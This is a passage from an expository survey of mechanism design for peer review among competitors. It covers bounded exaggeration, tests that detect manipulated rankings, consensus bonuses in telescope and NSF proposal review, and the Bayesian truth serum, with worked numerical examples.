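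Real neighbours may make more mistakes than this. Olckers and Walsh describe a survey in Abidjan, Côte d'Ivoire, that asked people to rank their neighbours from poorest to richest. The answers often formed circles, with *a* poorer than *b*, *b* poorer than *c* and *c* poorer than *a*, and they matched other measures of wealth only weakly. Trachtman, Permana and Sahadewo (2026), in *How much do our neighbors really know?*, ran an experiment in Central Java in which people ranked the welfare of others in their community. They found little evidence that neighbours were better informed about temporary setbacks. If a family has just lost its income, an inspector who measures current need may contradict several honest neighbours who agree with one another.

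An agency could respond by punishing only false claims people make about themselves, which are harder to excuse as mistakes. Checks would still protect a poor household from a neighbour's false accusation, because the agency would discover the truth and pay the aid. However, people could then accuse rivals without risk, and the agency would have to check every accusation.

### Limiting how far a claim can stretch

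Evidence can also make large lies impossible. An employee seeking promotion may have to support claims with sales figures or examples of work, which leave limited room for exaggeration. In *Self-Ratings and Peer Review*, Baumann (2018) studies a competition in which people submit an application about themselves and references about those they know, and can lie only to a certain extent.

Suppose three candidates are worth 10, 8 and 5, and the evidence prevents anyone from overstating or understating a value by more than 3.

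| Candidate | True value | Highest possible claim | Lowest possible reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 10 | 13 | 7 |
| b | 8 | 11 | 5 |
| c | 5 | 8 | 2 |

If all three overstate their own value and understate their rivals' value as much as they can, person *a* still claims the highest value and gets the best reports from the others, so the designer can choose the right person even though every report is false.

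In this setting, asking for the truth can be less informative than letting people exaggerate. A claim of 13 proves that the candidate is worth at least 10, because nobody worth less could make it, while a truthful claim of 10 proves only that the candidate is worth at least 7. Mechanism designers usually rely on the revelation principle, that for any rule, some rule under which people tell the truth achieves the same outcome. Baumann shows that this principle fails when people can lie only to a certain extent.

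Baumann also asks whether the best candidate can win in every equilibrium, which is a demanding standard. Impartial rules do badly by it because, for people who care only about winning, every set of reports is an equilibrium. In Baumann's competition, people can affect their own chances, so they have a reason to make the strongest claim their evidence allows.

The method depends on knowing how much people can exaggerate. Baumann's earlier version, *Identifying the best agent in a network* (2017), assumes that everybody knows the limit. The designer could make the wrong choice if the limit differed between candidates without anyone knowing. If b were a persuasive writer who could stretch a claim by 5, and a could stretch one by only 1, b would claim 13 and a would claim 11, so the designer would reward skill at exaggeration.

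### Asking a suspect to name somebody worse

A designer can also let participants choose whom to audit. Bao, Gangadharan and Leister (2025), in *Deterrence in networks*, consider offenders who know about one another's offences. When a regulator catches one of them, the suspect can name a peer who has committed a similar offence. The regulator investigates both and penalises only the one whose offence appears more severe.

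Suppose the suspect's offence has a severity of 6, and the suspect knows one peer at 4 and another at 9. Naming the peer at 4 would probably leave the suspect with the fine, while naming the one at 9 would probably shift it to that peer. Investigations can be wrong, so the suspect may still have to pay, but naming the worst offender they know gives them the best chance of escaping the fine. The regulator doesn't need a separate penalty for false reports, because a suspect who names anyone else is more likely to pay.

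The rule is also meant to reduce offending. Under the usual practice, the regulator penalises only the first suspect, so it makes no difference to offenders whether their acquaintances offend more or less than they do. Under the new rule, people who offend more than their acquaintances risk being named by them. Each therefore has a reason to offend a little less than the others, and when one cuts back, the others have a reason to cut back further. Bao and colleagues show that, under general conditions, the new rule leads to less offending than the usual practice.

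Bao and colleagues tested the rule in an experiment with 300 students, according to Olckers and Walsh. The rule deterred offending less than the theory predicted, and it made no difference which participants knew about which others. Bao and colleagues attribute this partly to how people reason. The prediction assumes an equilibrium, in which everyone responds correctly to what everyone else will do. Answers to a questionnaire suggested that some participants thought only a few steps ahead, for example by responding to how others would behave at first without considering that others would adjust too. A statistical model based on this kind of reasoning fitted the participants' choices better than the equilibrium did.

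The rule doesn't carry over directly to prizes. If a competitor named a peer and the better of the two won, the competitor would name the weakest person they knew. The designer would learn who was worst, which is rarely a prize committee's goal.

### Detecting manipulation in rankings

When checking reports one by one is too expensive, the organisers can look for signs of manipulation in the rankings as a whole. Stelmakh and colleagues, who ran the ranking game described earlier, designed a test of whether reviewers' rankings help their own work more than chance would explain.

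The null hypothesis, which the test tries to reject, is that a reviewer's ranking does not depend on which work is their own. An honest reviewer would rank the same four essays in the same order whichever other essay they had written. A successful liar would not, because the best lie depends on which rivals are closest. The test has four steps:

1. For each reviewer, find the final position of their own work. Subtract the average position it would have had if the reviewer had ranked their assigned works in random order. Add up these differences for all reviewers.
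2. Shuffle the authors at random, so that each reviewer is paired with somebody else's work, but never with one they reviewed. Calculate the total again as if these pairings were real.
3. Repeat the shuffle many times. Stelmakh and colleagues used 100 shuffles in their evaluation.
4. Conclude that manipulation has taken place if the real total is lower than about 95% of the shuffled ones.

For example, a reviewer with four works to rank can put them in 24 orders. If the reviewer's own work would finish at position 8.5 on average across those orders but finishes eighth, the difference is −0.5, and the negative sign means that the ranking helped the reviewer. A single case could easily be luck, but luck should help about as much when the test pairs reviewers with other people's work. Dividing the total for the real pairings by the number of works gives the average number of places that reviewers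 gained compared with ranking at random.

Stelmakh and colleagues prove that, if nobody is manipulating, this test raises a false alarm at most 5% of the time, or whatever limit the organisers choose. The guarantee holds however the organisers combine the rankings, but it depends on two assumptions. One is that they assign works to reviewers at random, apart from avoiding conflicts of interest. This is realistic for a large class, but not for a conference that matches papers to reviewers' expertise.

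The other assumption is that honest differences of opinion are unrelated to the reviewer's own work. This would be false if, for example, students who write better essays are also more accurate graders. Stelmakh and colleagues simulated this case and found that false alarms stayed below 5%. They did not simulate reviewers who believe in a certain method. Such reviewers may use the method themselves and honestly prefer other papers that use it, so their rankings would depend on their own work without any intention to manipulate.

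### The value of an impartial ranking

The test can run on the participants' rankings alone, but it works much better with outside information, such as an impartial ranking of the works by an instructor or independent reviewer. The test then checks whether each reviewer's ranking would have helped that reviewer if everyone else had reported impartially.

To measure how often the test detected manipulation, Stelmakh and colleagues repeatedly drew 20 of the 55 students to fill the 20 positions in the game. Nearly all the students had tried to manipulate in every round. The table shows the percentage of 1,000 draws in which the test detected manipulation.

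| Information used | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With impartial rankings | 61 | 57 | 87 | 100 | 9 |
| Participants' rankings only | 17 | 2 | 16 | 1 | 8 |

With impartial rankings, detection improved as the students got better at lying. The test checks only for manipulation that works, so it misses clumsy lies such as the reversed rankings that were common in the first round.

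Without impartial rankings, the test compares each liar with other liars. Ranking one's nearest rivals last works against honest opponents, but may not work when everyone else is manipulating. In the second and fourth rounds, almost everyone was trying to manipulate, yet the test flagged manipulation less often than the 5% false-alarm rate it allows.

The poor result in the fifth round seems to have been bad luck. Stelmakh and colleagues attribute it to how the game assigned players to one another, which left few opportunities to gain by lying. When they simulated each round's mix of strategies with 1,000 different assignments, the test with impartial rankings detected manipulation for every round, though not in every simulation. Real organisers usually have only one assignment, so they can be just as unlucky. Combining results from several years of the same course may help.

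The test still worked well in simulations with an imperfect impartial ranking, which put two players whose values differed by three in the wrong order about 24% of the time. But organisers who had a reliable ranking of every work would hardly need the participants' opinions. The stronger version of the test is most useful for finding out whether manipulation is a serious problem, either in a trial or in one year of a course when the instructor grades everything.

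A positive result shows that manipulation probably occurred in the group, but it doesn't identify who was responsible. Stelmakh and colleagues regard this as an advantage, because the test cannot lead to personal accusations. They also warn that organisers who apply the test selectively to one part of a group could make discriminatory claims, and advise them to fix the procedure in advance. They propose using the test mainly to help organisers decide whether manipulation does enough harm to justify the loss of accuracy under an impartial rule.

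### How many of the accused are innocent?

Suppose that a designer had a test for individuals that caught 80% of liars and wrongly flagged 5% of honest people. If 5% of 2,000 participants lie, there are 100 liars and 1,900 honest people. The test flags 80 of the liars and 95 of the honest people, so the innocent share of those it flags is

95/(80 + 95) ≈ 54%

More than half of the people the test flags are honest, because honest people far outnumber liars and the test wrongly flags some of them. The share depends heavily on how common lying is.

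| Share of participants who lie | Liars flagged | Honest people flagged | Innocent share of those flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 800 | 50 | 6% |
| 20% | 320 | 80 | 20% |
| 5% | 80 | 95 | 54% |
| 1% | 16 | 99 | 86% |

Lying can be common when it carries no risk of punishment. In the adding-up experiment by Leibbrandt and colleagues, 43% of reports understated a rival's score. But a successful audit reduces lying, so a larger share of the people it flags are innocent. If the threat of punishment deters everyone from lying, then everyone the audit flags is innocent.

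Waiting for a second flag would help if the test's mistakes were independent from one round to the next. With 5% of participants lying in both rounds, the test would flag 64 liars and about five honest people twice, so the share of innocent people among those flagged would fall to about 7%. But the mistakes may not be independent, because a reviewer with unusual but sincere opinions is likely to look suspicious every time.

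### What such evidence can justify

Evidence about the whole group can justify changing the rules, for instance by adopting an impartial mechanism the next year, but not punishing anyone in particular. Disqualifying everyone flagged by a test for individuals, even one as good as the test above, would exclude more honest people than liars.

The mildest response is to discard suspicious reports. This limits the damage but doesn't deter a purely selfish person. If the designer discards 80% of false reports and does nothing else, a lie that would gain 5 still gains 1 on average. Discarding reports may deter people who are uncomfortable about lying, since their discomfort has to outweigh a gain of only 1.

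A small penalty could deter even selfish people. If the test catches 80% of liars and flags 5% of honest people, lying raises the chance of being penalized by 75 percentage points, so a penalty of about 6.7 is enough to offset a gain of 5. An honest participant would lose about 0.33 on average. That might be acceptable if the penalty were a few marks or part of a bonus, although it would still be unfair to the honest people who were penalized. Such a small penalty is enough only because the test covers everyone and catches most liars. If the designer could test just one person in ten, the penalty would have to be ten times as large.

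When there is a ground truth, the designer can treat a flag as a reason to look more closely. In the example, this means checking the reports of 175 people instead of 2,000. An instructor can regrade the essays behind the flagged reports, or compare students' marks with those for a few essays graded in advance. But honest graders also make mistakes, so the instructor has to decide how large an error to punish. If honest marks are usually within five points of the instructor's, punishing only errors of more than ten points would spare most honest students, but it would also let a dishonest student take up to ten points off a rival's mark without risk. The audit would then limit the size of lies, much as the evidence does in Baumann's competition, but not eliminate them.

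Proving that a reviewer broke a conduct rule is easier than proving that a low score was insincere. *Rejoinder* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes how ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, used "prompt watermarks", hidden markers in the submitted papers, to discourage reviewers from using AI tools where the rules did not allow them. The markers checked how reviewers produced their reviews, but not whether they believed their scores.

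## Rewards for agreeing with the consensus

When nobody can check a report against the facts, a designer can still compare it with other people's reports and reward those who agree. Write B for the scale of the reward, and L for what a liar expects to lose per unit of that scale. Someone who cares only about the prize and the reward then has no reason to lie if

BL ≥ ΔV

If lying gains a participant 5 but loses them a quarter of the reward on average, the reward must be worth at least 20 for lying to bring no net gain. The designer never has to accuse anyone, because participants whose reports disagree with the rest earn less.

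### Ranking rivals as the community would

The reward can be a better chance of winning the prize itself. Merrifield and Saari (2009), in *Telescope time without tears*, proposed this for observatories after Merrifield, an astronomer, received 113 proposals to assess in three weeks. Their procedure works as follows:

1. Each applicant submits a proposal in a particular subfield.
2. The observatory sends every applicant m rival proposals from the same subfield, replacing any that would involve a conflict of interest.
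3. Applicants rank these proposals in the order in which they expect the community to rank them, even if they would prefer a different order.
4. The observatory rejects the proposal of anyone who misses the deadline for the ranking.
5. The observatory merges the rankings with a Borda count. A first place earns m − 1 points, a second place m − 2, and a last place none. Dividing each proposal's total by the highest possible total gives it a score between 0 and 1.
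6. The observatory compares each applicant's ranking with the order of the same m proposals in the merged list. Applicants whose rankings match it closely move up a few places.

The total D adds up how many places each proposal in the applicant's ranking is from its position in the merged order. With seven proposals, D is 0 for a perfect match and 24 for an exact reversal, so the applicant's accuracy is 1 − D/24.

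Merrifield and Saari simulated a round with 100 applicants. Of these, 85% could correctly order any two proposals more than ten places apart in merit, 10% ranked at random and 5% reversed the true order. The accuracy scores separated these groups fairly well. Based on the simulation, they suggested moving applicants up if their accuracy was above 0.6 and down if it was below 0.3, by up to ten places. They argued that such moves would do little damage because reviewers cannot reliably tell apart proposals that close in merit. They also suggested leaving out an applicant's own ranking when calculating the list used to judge it, so that applicants could not shift that list towards their own ranking.

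A designer who pays applicants in money has to know how much the prize is worth to each of them. Naghizadeh and Liu (2013), in *Incentives, Quality, and Risks*, point out that rewarding applicants with a better chance of the prize avoids this problem. The gain from lying and the loss of the reward are then both changes in the chance of winning, so the value of the prize, V, cancels out. However, moving up a few places doesn't help an applicant who has no hope of winning, so this reward gives that applicant no reason to be honest.

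### The NSF trial

NSF, the US science funder, tried a milder version in 2013 with proposals for research on sensors. According to NSF's *Information to Principal Investigators (PIs) Planning to Submit Proposals*, staff would divide the proposals into groups of about 25 to 40, and each applicant would have 30 days to review and rank seven others from the same group. As in the telescope scheme, applicants had to predict the group's ranking, and anyone who failed to finish was disqualified. The bonus was

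2 × (1 − D/24) places

where a place is the average difference in score between neighbours in the merged list. An applicant could therefore rise by at most two places, and only relative to people who earned less.

In an example from NSF, a reviewer's ranking has a D of 18, which earns a bonus of half a place. Ranking the seven proposals at random would give a slightly better D of 16 on average, and a bonus of two-thirds of a place. An applicant could therefore gain at most about one and a third places by ranking carefully instead of at random.

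Having to review rivals did not deter applicants. The call drew 131 projects, the programme's highest number in several years, and the reviews were about 40% longer than usual. The extra length may reflect more effort, but it is not evidence that the rankings were honest.

### When a reviewer expects the group to be wrong

The main objection to such a bonus is that it can reward people for repeating a mistake. The argument has four premises:

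1. The bonus depends on agreement with the merged list, whatever the proposals are really worth.
2. A reviewer sometimes has good reason to expect the group to misjudge a proposal, for instance because few of the others understand the method.
3. One ranking out of seven is usually too little to correct the merged list.
4. The reviewer wants the bonus more than they want to support the proposal.

The reviewer therefore does best by ranking the proposal where they expect the group to put it. Suppose a reviewer thinks a speculative proposal is the best of seven but expects the group to put it fifth. Ranking it first puts it four places above its expected rank and pushes four other proposals down one place each, so D is 8 and the bonus falls from two places to one and a third.

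If every reviewer reasons this way, a proposal can fail even though most of them privately admire it. Applicants who foresee this will submit safer proposals. Naghizadeh and Liu compare the situation to Keynes's beauty contest, in which newspaper readers win by picking the faces that other readers pick.

These rules ask reviewers to predict the consensus, so a reviewer who hides their own opinion isn't manipulating. The designer may get honest answers and still not learn what anyone thinks of the proposals.

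The first premise is true by design, and the third is usually true when each proposal has several reviewers. But the bonus favours safe proposals only if reviewers also expect one another to be cautious. Merrifield and Saari considered "conservative mediocrity" perhaps the greatest potential concern about their scheme, and suggested telling all applicants to support exciting, speculative science. Reviewers would then expect such proposals to rank highly, and so would rank them highly themselves.

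This reply could work against excessive caution if reviewers expect one another to follow the instruction, but it doesn't help with other shared mistakes. For example, a reviewer who notices a flaw in a fashionable, speculative proposal would still lose part of the bonus by ranking it low. Some forms of peer prediction, described in the next section, can reward a truthful report even when it goes against the majority.

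### Which lies the bonus deters

Naghizadeh and Liu analysed the NSF rules before the trial began. They simulated a group of 25 proposals with seven reviews each and funding for the top 15%, averaging over 100,000 random assignments of reviewers. One applicant, whose proposal was just below the funding line, submitted the reverse of their true ranking while everyone else was honest. This could change the applicant's chance of funding by as much as 30% without the bonus, but lowered it by about 8% when the bonus was included.

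Even when everyone was honest and accurate, the bonus also disadvantaged reviewers who were unlucky in the proposals they received. A mediocre proposal can earn a high merged score if most of its reviewers compare it with weak ones. A reviewer who compares it with strong ones will rightly rank it low and lose part of the bonus. NSF had expected equally good reviewers to move up equally, but in the simulation these differences changed the chances of funding by about 4%. Naghizadeh and Liu considered this acceptable because the bonus deterred reversed rankings. Assigning each reviewer a more even mix of strong and weak proposals would reduce the differences.

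The bonus can also penalize people who do excellent research but are poor at predicting the group's ranking. Cembrano and colleagues object that the most accurate reviewers may not have the projects most worthy of telescope time. They also note that the method offers no theoretical guarantee of honesty.

Naghizadeh and Liu acknowledge that they tested only one kind of lie, and that others might harm a rival while keeping some of the bonus. A lie aimed at one close rival does this. Suppose 25 applicants compete for four grants, and neighbouring proposals are about 0.04 apart in merged score. The fifth-placed applicant has to rank the fourth-placed proposal along with some much weaker ones. The applicant moves this rival down three places, which moves three weak proposals up one place each.

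Each place in one reviewer's ranking equals 1/42 of the scale, so the rival loses about 0.07. The applicant's D is 6, so the applicant loses a quarter of the bonus, or 0.02. The applicant started 0.04 behind the rival and is now 0.01 ahead, while the proposal in sixth place is still 0.02 behind the applicant. On average, the lie therefore helps an applicant who knows which rival to target. If the bonus were about seven places instead of two, the applicant would lose as much as the rival did. But in a group of 25, score changes that large could matter more than the quality of the proposals.

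### What two applicants can do together

The bonus is even less effective when one applicant lies to help another. Naghizadeh and Liu simulated a case in which the applicant with the eighth-best proposal reviews an ally's, which is sixth-best. The helper ranks the ally's proposal first and puts the others in reverse order. This lowers the helper's chance of funding by only about 0.3% and raises the ally's by nearly 30%. The helper has little chance of funding anyway, so losing the bonus hardly matters.

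In a group of 25, one reviewer who wants to help an ally has about a 29% chance of being assigned the ally's proposal. An applicant could improve these odds by persuading colleagues to submit weak proposals just to become reviewers. Two applicants with fairly strong proposals can also gain by ranking each other first and everyone else honestly.

The trial's rules made such arrangements easier. Applicants saw a list of everyone in their group so that they could declare conflicts of interest, but nobody knew who had written which review. Naghizadeh and Liu suggest collecting the declarations before applicants see the list, and never letting two applicants review each other. The second rule stops two applicants from trading favours in the same round, but an ally could still repay a favour in a later one. They also suggest that an expert panel check the highest-ranked proposals, which would catch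 some undeserving ones regardless of why they ranked highly.

Such a panel could also help with proposals that divide opinion. In a further simulation, honest reviewers placed one controversial proposal either well above or well below its true merit. When the proposal was third-best in the group, it lost support, because enthusiastic reviewers could hardly raise it further while hostile ones could pull it down. When it was ninth-best, it gained support, because the enthusiasts lifted it towards the funding line. Naghizadeh and Liu propose using wide disagreement as a signal that a proposal needs further discussion or a second round of reviews. This would also help identify reviewers who lost their bonus only because they had to judge a divisive proposal.

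### Giving accurate graders more weight

Researchers have applied similar ideas to peer grading by students. In their survey, Olckers and Walsh classify two schemes from 2014, Walsh's own PeerRank and de Alfaro and Shavlovsky's CrowdGrader, as rewarding consensus. Both concern work that has a correct grade, at least in principle, so students who grade honestly and carefully have a reason to agree.

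PeerRank gives more weight to the marks of students whose own work earns high grades, on the assumption that people who do good work are also good at judging it. Because the grades and weights depend on each other, the method recalculates both until they stop changing. An extended version also rewards students for giving marks close to the final grades. CrowdGrader instead estimates each student's accuracy from the marks they give, and bases part of their grade on how well they review. This avoids PeerRank's assumption, which is doubtful if the best researchers are not always the best reviewers, as critics of the NSF trial observed.

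Weights limit the harm that a careless grader does but, as with the weighted version of PeerNomination, they can create a reason to lie. Suppose c receives 40 from a and 80 from b. If a and b both have grades of 80, their marks count equally, and c gets 60. If c's harsh marking lowers a's grade to 60, a's mark counts for less and c's grade rises to

(60 × 40 + 80 × 80)/(60 + 80) ≈ 63

With a simple average, c could not have gained by lowering a's mark. The reward for accuracy therefore has to be worth more than those three marks.

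Grades let students show how large a difference they see between submissions, which rankings don't. Olckers and Walsh quote de Alfaro and Shavlovsky's finding that students were uneasy about ranking one another, because a ranking treats two nearly equal submissions the same way as an excellent one and one that doesn't work. But even with grades, a student who finds an error that everyone else missed will still look inaccurate for disagreeing with the consensus, unless the instructor checks.

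### ALMA without a bonus

The ALMA observatory, which runs the largest test of applicant review in astronomy, does not reward reviewers for agreeing with one another. It disqualifies reviewers who fail to rank their ten proposals, but it does not penalize those whose rankings differ from the others'. ALMA first tried the system on 249 proposals, according to *Analysis of the ALMA Cycle 8 Distributed Peer Review Process* (2022), and then became the first observatory to allocate most of its time this way.

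In June 2026, Carpenter and Corvillón compared 8,086 proposals that applicants had reviewed since 2021 with earlier ones reviewed by panels. They measured how far each proposal's ten ranks spread around their average. Panel members had given scores instead of ranks, so the researchers converted those scores into simulated rankings of ten.

| Reviewers | Typical spread of ranks, in places | Pairs of proposals that two reviewers put in the same order |
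|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 2.63 | 56–57% |
| Panels before discussion | 2.59 | 56–57% |
| Panels after discussion | 2.40 | 63–71% |

Applicants disagreed with one another hardly more than panel members had before their meetings. Both groups disagreed a lot, given that two people ranking at random would put half of all pairs in the same order. About 26% of the proposals that applicants reviewed were ranked first by one applicant and last by another.

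A bonus for agreement would work poorly with so much honest disagreement, because it would often go to reviewers who happened to agree with the others. Merrifield and Saari's simulated reviewers were much more consistent. The comparison isn't a controlled experiment, because ALMA began hiding applicants' identities from reviewers when it adopted applicant review, and the effects of the two changes are hard to separate.

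Carpenter and Corvillón studied which proposals did well, how varied the top ones were, how much reviewers disagreed and how good their comments were, but did not set out to test for strategic ranking. The similar spread of ranks suggests that applicants were not manipulating on a large scale in ways that increased disagreement, but occasional lies about close rivals could easily fail to show up in it. The statistical test by Stelmakh and colleagues would be difficult to apply because it requires random assignment, and ALMA matches proposals to reviewers' expertise.

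In 2025, other reviewers rated 54% of a sample of reviews as high quality, 36% as adequate and 10% as low quality. With ten reviews per proposal, an applicant has about a 65% chance of receiving at least one low-quality review. Carpenter and Corvillón suggest that compulsory reviewing may contribute to low-quality reviews, since it includes people who would otherwise have declined.

### How far one ALMA reviewer can climb

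A reviewer at ALMA can improve their own proposal's rank only by lowering the ranks of rival proposals. A reviewer who ranks one set of ten can lower at most nine of them, because moving some down must move at least one up. In a single list of about 1,600 proposals, the reviewer can therefore gain at most nine places, and only if all nine rivals were just ahead.

The realistic gain is much smaller. About 15% of proposals rank ahead of an applicant near the funding line, so a typical set of ten includes only one or two of them. Even overtaking them all would move the applicant up only one or two places.

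Since 2023, ALMA has adjusted the rankings so that proposals compete within five scientific categories. Overtaking a rival in the same category therefore moves a proposal up about five places in the full list. On this estimate, a successful lie would typically gain five to ten places, less than 1% of the list, and at most about 45 in theory.

The lie can hurt its target more than it helps the liar. If one of a proposal's ten reviewers ranks it last instead of first, its average rank worsens by 0.9. Chance in which ten reviewers it gets typically shifts that average by about 2.63/√10, or 0.8.

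One reviewer has more influence in a small group. In the NSF trial, an applicant in a group of 25 ranked seven of their 24 rivals, or 29%, while an ALMA reviewer with one set of proposals ranks less than 1% of theirs. A large competition therefore needs a bonus less, although its size does little to protect it when many people lie at once.

### Other trials and duties to review

The Gemini Observatory uses applicant review for its fast-turnaround proposals, which can receive at most 10% of its observing time, according to *Distributed peer review enhanced with natural language processing and machine learning* (2020). In an earlier trial with Canadian-led proposals, *The Gemini Observatory Fast Turnaround Program* (2014) found some correlation between the applicants' ranking and the regular committee's grades. Applicants and committee agreed about the weakest proposals, but the committee's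 favourites were not in the trial. The review form also let applicants flag a "fatal flaw", such as the work having already been done. This helps with a weakness Merrifield and Saari had acknowledged in their own scheme, where reviewers who submit only a ranking cannot explain such problems.

*Evaluating Distributed Peer Review at the Volkswagen Foundation* describes a 2024 trial in which the German research funder had both a panel and the applicants themselves review proposals, and committed to funding those chosen by either method. Social Science Space's *Could Distributed Peer Review Better Decide Grant Funding?* (2025) reports only some overlap between the two sets of results. Two expert panels can also disagree about the same proposals, so this doesn't show that the applicants chose badly.

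The reviewing duties at the computer science conferences ICLR, NeurIPS and ACL apply on a much larger scale, but they leave gaps. Arbuzov and colleagues report that one qualified author can cover several papers at ICLR and ACL, and that about a fifth of the submissions to ICLR in 2026 had no author to serve as a reviewer. A duty to review increases the supply of reviews but does not by itself give authors a reason to judge their competitors honestly.

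## Paying for truth without knowing it: peer prediction

Peer prediction pays reviewers according to how much their reports help predict what another reviewer will report. It doesn't simply reward agreement, unlike a bonus for matching the consensus, which can pay reviewers to repeat a mistake they expect the others to make. If reviewers' honest impressions of a candidate tend to be correlated, a truthful report is better evidence of what another reviewer will say than a false one, even when it comes from a reviewer who expects to be in the minority.

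### Paying for an honest forecast

Peer prediction builds on proper scoring rules, which are formulas for paying forecasters so that they expect to earn the most by stating what they believe. Suppose that someone forecasts that an event has probability y. Witkowski and Parkes (2014), in *A Robust Bayesian Truth Serum for Small Populations*, use a quadratic rule that pays

2y − y² if the event happens, and 1 − y² if it doesn't.

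A forecaster who believes that the true probability is p then expects to earn

p(2y − y²) + (1 − p)(1 − y²) = 1 − p + p² − (p − y)²

Only the last term depends on the forecast, so the forecaster expects to lose the square of the distance between what they say and what they believe. Someone who believes an event has a 70% chance expects 0.79 from saying so and 0.70 from claiming to be certain.

A scoring rule needs an event that the designer can observe, but a funder never learns how a rejected project would have turned out. In 2005, Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser proposed using another participant's report as the event. As Faltings (2023) explains in *Game-theoretic Mechanisms for Eliciting Accurate Information*, the designer takes each report, works out how someone giving it truthfully would forecast a randomly chosen peer's report, and scores that forecast against what the peer reported.

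Suppose that a candidate is equally likely to be strong or weak, and that each reviewer privately reaches the right conclusion 80% of the time. Economists call this private conclusion a signal. A reviewer whose signal is "strong" believes that the candidate is strong with probability 0.8, and so expects another reviewer to have the same signal with probability

0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68

A reviewer whose signal is "strong" puts the chance that another reviewer's signal is also "strong" at 0.68, and a reviewer whose signal is "weak" puts it at 0.32. The designer converts each report into the corresponding forecast. If the others are truthful, an honest report produces the forecast that the reviewer believes. A false report produces a forecast that is off by 0.36, which lowers the reviewer's expected reward by 0.36², or about 0.13.

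To do this, the designer has to know the figures 0.68 and 0.32, which have to be the same for every reviewer. Faltings writes that this is why nobody has used the method in practice.

### A truth serum for small groups

The designer can avoid this problem by asking the participants for forecasts. In Prelec's Bayesian truth serum (2004), participants give their own answer and forecast how others will answer. Answers are rewarded if they turn out to be more common than the group predicted. Telling the truth is then the best strategy in a large enough group, but the designer cannot tell how large the group must be without knowing what the participants believe. In a three-participant example from Witkowski and Parkes, a participant expects a score of −0.45 from telling the truth and 0.30 from lying.

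Their own version, which they first published in 2012, works with as few as three people. For a participant i who reports on a candidate, it has five steps:

1. i submits a report x_i, which is 1 for "strong" and 0 for "weak", and a forecast y_i of the chance that another reviewer will report "strong".
2. The designer picks two other reviewers of the same candidate, j and k.
3. The designer calculates how far j's forecast can move in both directions without leaving the range from 0 to 1. This distance is δ = min(y_j, 1 − y_j).
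4. If i reported "strong", the designer shifts j's forecast up, to y′ = y_j + δ. If i reported "weak", the designer shifts it down, to y′ = y_j − δ.
5. Using the quadratic rule, the designer scores both the shifted forecast y′ and i's own forecast y_i against k's report, and pays i the sum.

The score for y_i gives i a reason to forecast honestly, and the score for y′ gives i a reason to be honest about the candidate. Since j's forecast reflects only j's signal, i's signal adds information. If i knew what j had seen, a signal of "strong" would make i more optimistic than j about k's report, and "weak" would make i less optimistic. Shifting j's forecast in the direction of i's true signal therefore always leaves it closer to what i would believe than shifting it the other way would. The closer forecast always scores higher on average under the quadratic rule, but not under some other proper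 scoring rules, such as the logarithmic one.

### What a lie costs

In the example with 80% accuracy, suppose that i's signal is "strong" and that j and k are truthful. If j's signal is also "strong", the candidate is strong with probability 0.94, so k will report "strong" with probability 0.765. If j's signal is "weak", the two signals cancel out, and k will report "strong" with probability 0.5.

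| j's signal | Chance | j's forecast | Chance that k reports "strong" | i's expected score for the truth, "strong" | i's expected score for the lie, "weak" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.765 | 0.765 (forecast shifted to 1) | 0.656 (shifted to 0.36) |
| Weak | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.5 | 0.730 (shifted to 0.64) | 0.500 (shifted to 0) |
| Average | | | | 0.754 | 0.606 |

Before rounding, the truthful report earns 0.1475 more than the lie. This difference is L, the expected loss from lying per unit of payment. The score for i's own forecast is the same either way.

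If the designer multiplies every score by B, a lie costs BL on average. As with a consensus bonus, lying then brings no net gain if

BL ≥ ΔV

To outweigh a gain of 5, B must therefore be at least 5/0.1475, or about 34. A truthful participant then earns about 52 on average for a report and forecast on one candidate, because the score for an honest forecast adds 0.782 to the 0.754 in the table. The designer could save money by paying only enough for the forecast to keep it honest.

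The required payment depends heavily on how much reviewers know. If both kinds of candidate are equally likely and each signal is correct with probability a, the formula gives L = u²(1 − u²)², where u = 2a − 1.

| Signals that are correct | L | B needed to outweigh a gain of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.037 | 136 |
| 70% | 0.113 | 44 |
| 80% | 0.147 | 34 |
| 90% | 0.083 | 60 |
| 95% | 0.029 | 171 |

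When signals are poor, one person's view barely helps predict another's. When they are very good, reviewers' forecasts are already close to 0 or 1, which leaves little room to shift them, so truthful and false reports earn similar scores. In that case, a plain reward for agreement would deter lying more cheaply.

### Candidates with a reputation

The serum is more useful when a reviewer's honest view goes against what most people expect. Suppose everyone is initially 90% sure that a candidate is strong. A reviewer whose signal is "weak" still expects another reviewer to report "strong" with probability 0.62, so a reward for agreement would favour saying "strong". Under the serum, truthfully reporting "weak" earns 0.14 more than reporting "strong", because the other reviewers' forecasts already reflect the candidate's reputation and the weak signal is a reason to lower them.

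In a contest, however, reviewers are usually tempted to report that a strong rival is weak. When the rival has this good a reputation, that lie lowers the reviewer's expected score by only about 0.05, so B has to be about 101 to outweigh a gain of 5. The loss is small because other reviewers' forecasts are mostly around 0.78, and shifting them up to 1 or down to 0.57 takes them almost equally far from the truth. The serum therefore protects strong candidates least, even though rivals have the most reason to mark them down.

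### What participants have to believe

Participants must share the same beliefs about how common strong candidates are and how reliable the signals are, though the designer doesn't need to know those beliefs. Competitors who know one another may have different beliefs. Suppose i has worked with a candidate and is 90% sure they are strong, while the other reviewers start at 50%. If i then reads a disappointing proposal, i still expects more reports of "strong" than the others forecast. Reporting "strong" shifts their forecasts up, closer to i's belief, so i earns about 0.09 more than by telling the truth.

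Another method by Witkowski and Parkes allows participants to have different starting beliefs, but the designer has to question them before and after they get their signals. That is impossible when neighbours have known one another for years.

Reporters' signals must also carry information about one another. If the designer scores a report against something unrelated to the reporter's signal, honest reporting earns no extra reward. *Theorist Toolbox* (Koren, 2026) describes a scheme for rewarding honest grading, drafted by language models, that failed for this reason. An automated reviewer rejected it because the benchmark was independent of what the grader had seen.

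The basic serum handles only yes-or-no signals, so it suits nominations better than grades. *A Robust Bayesian Truth Serum for Non-Binary Signals* (Radanovic and Faltings, 2013) extends it to signals with more than two values. Participants then have to forecast how often others will give each answer, which is harder.

### When everyone gives the same answer

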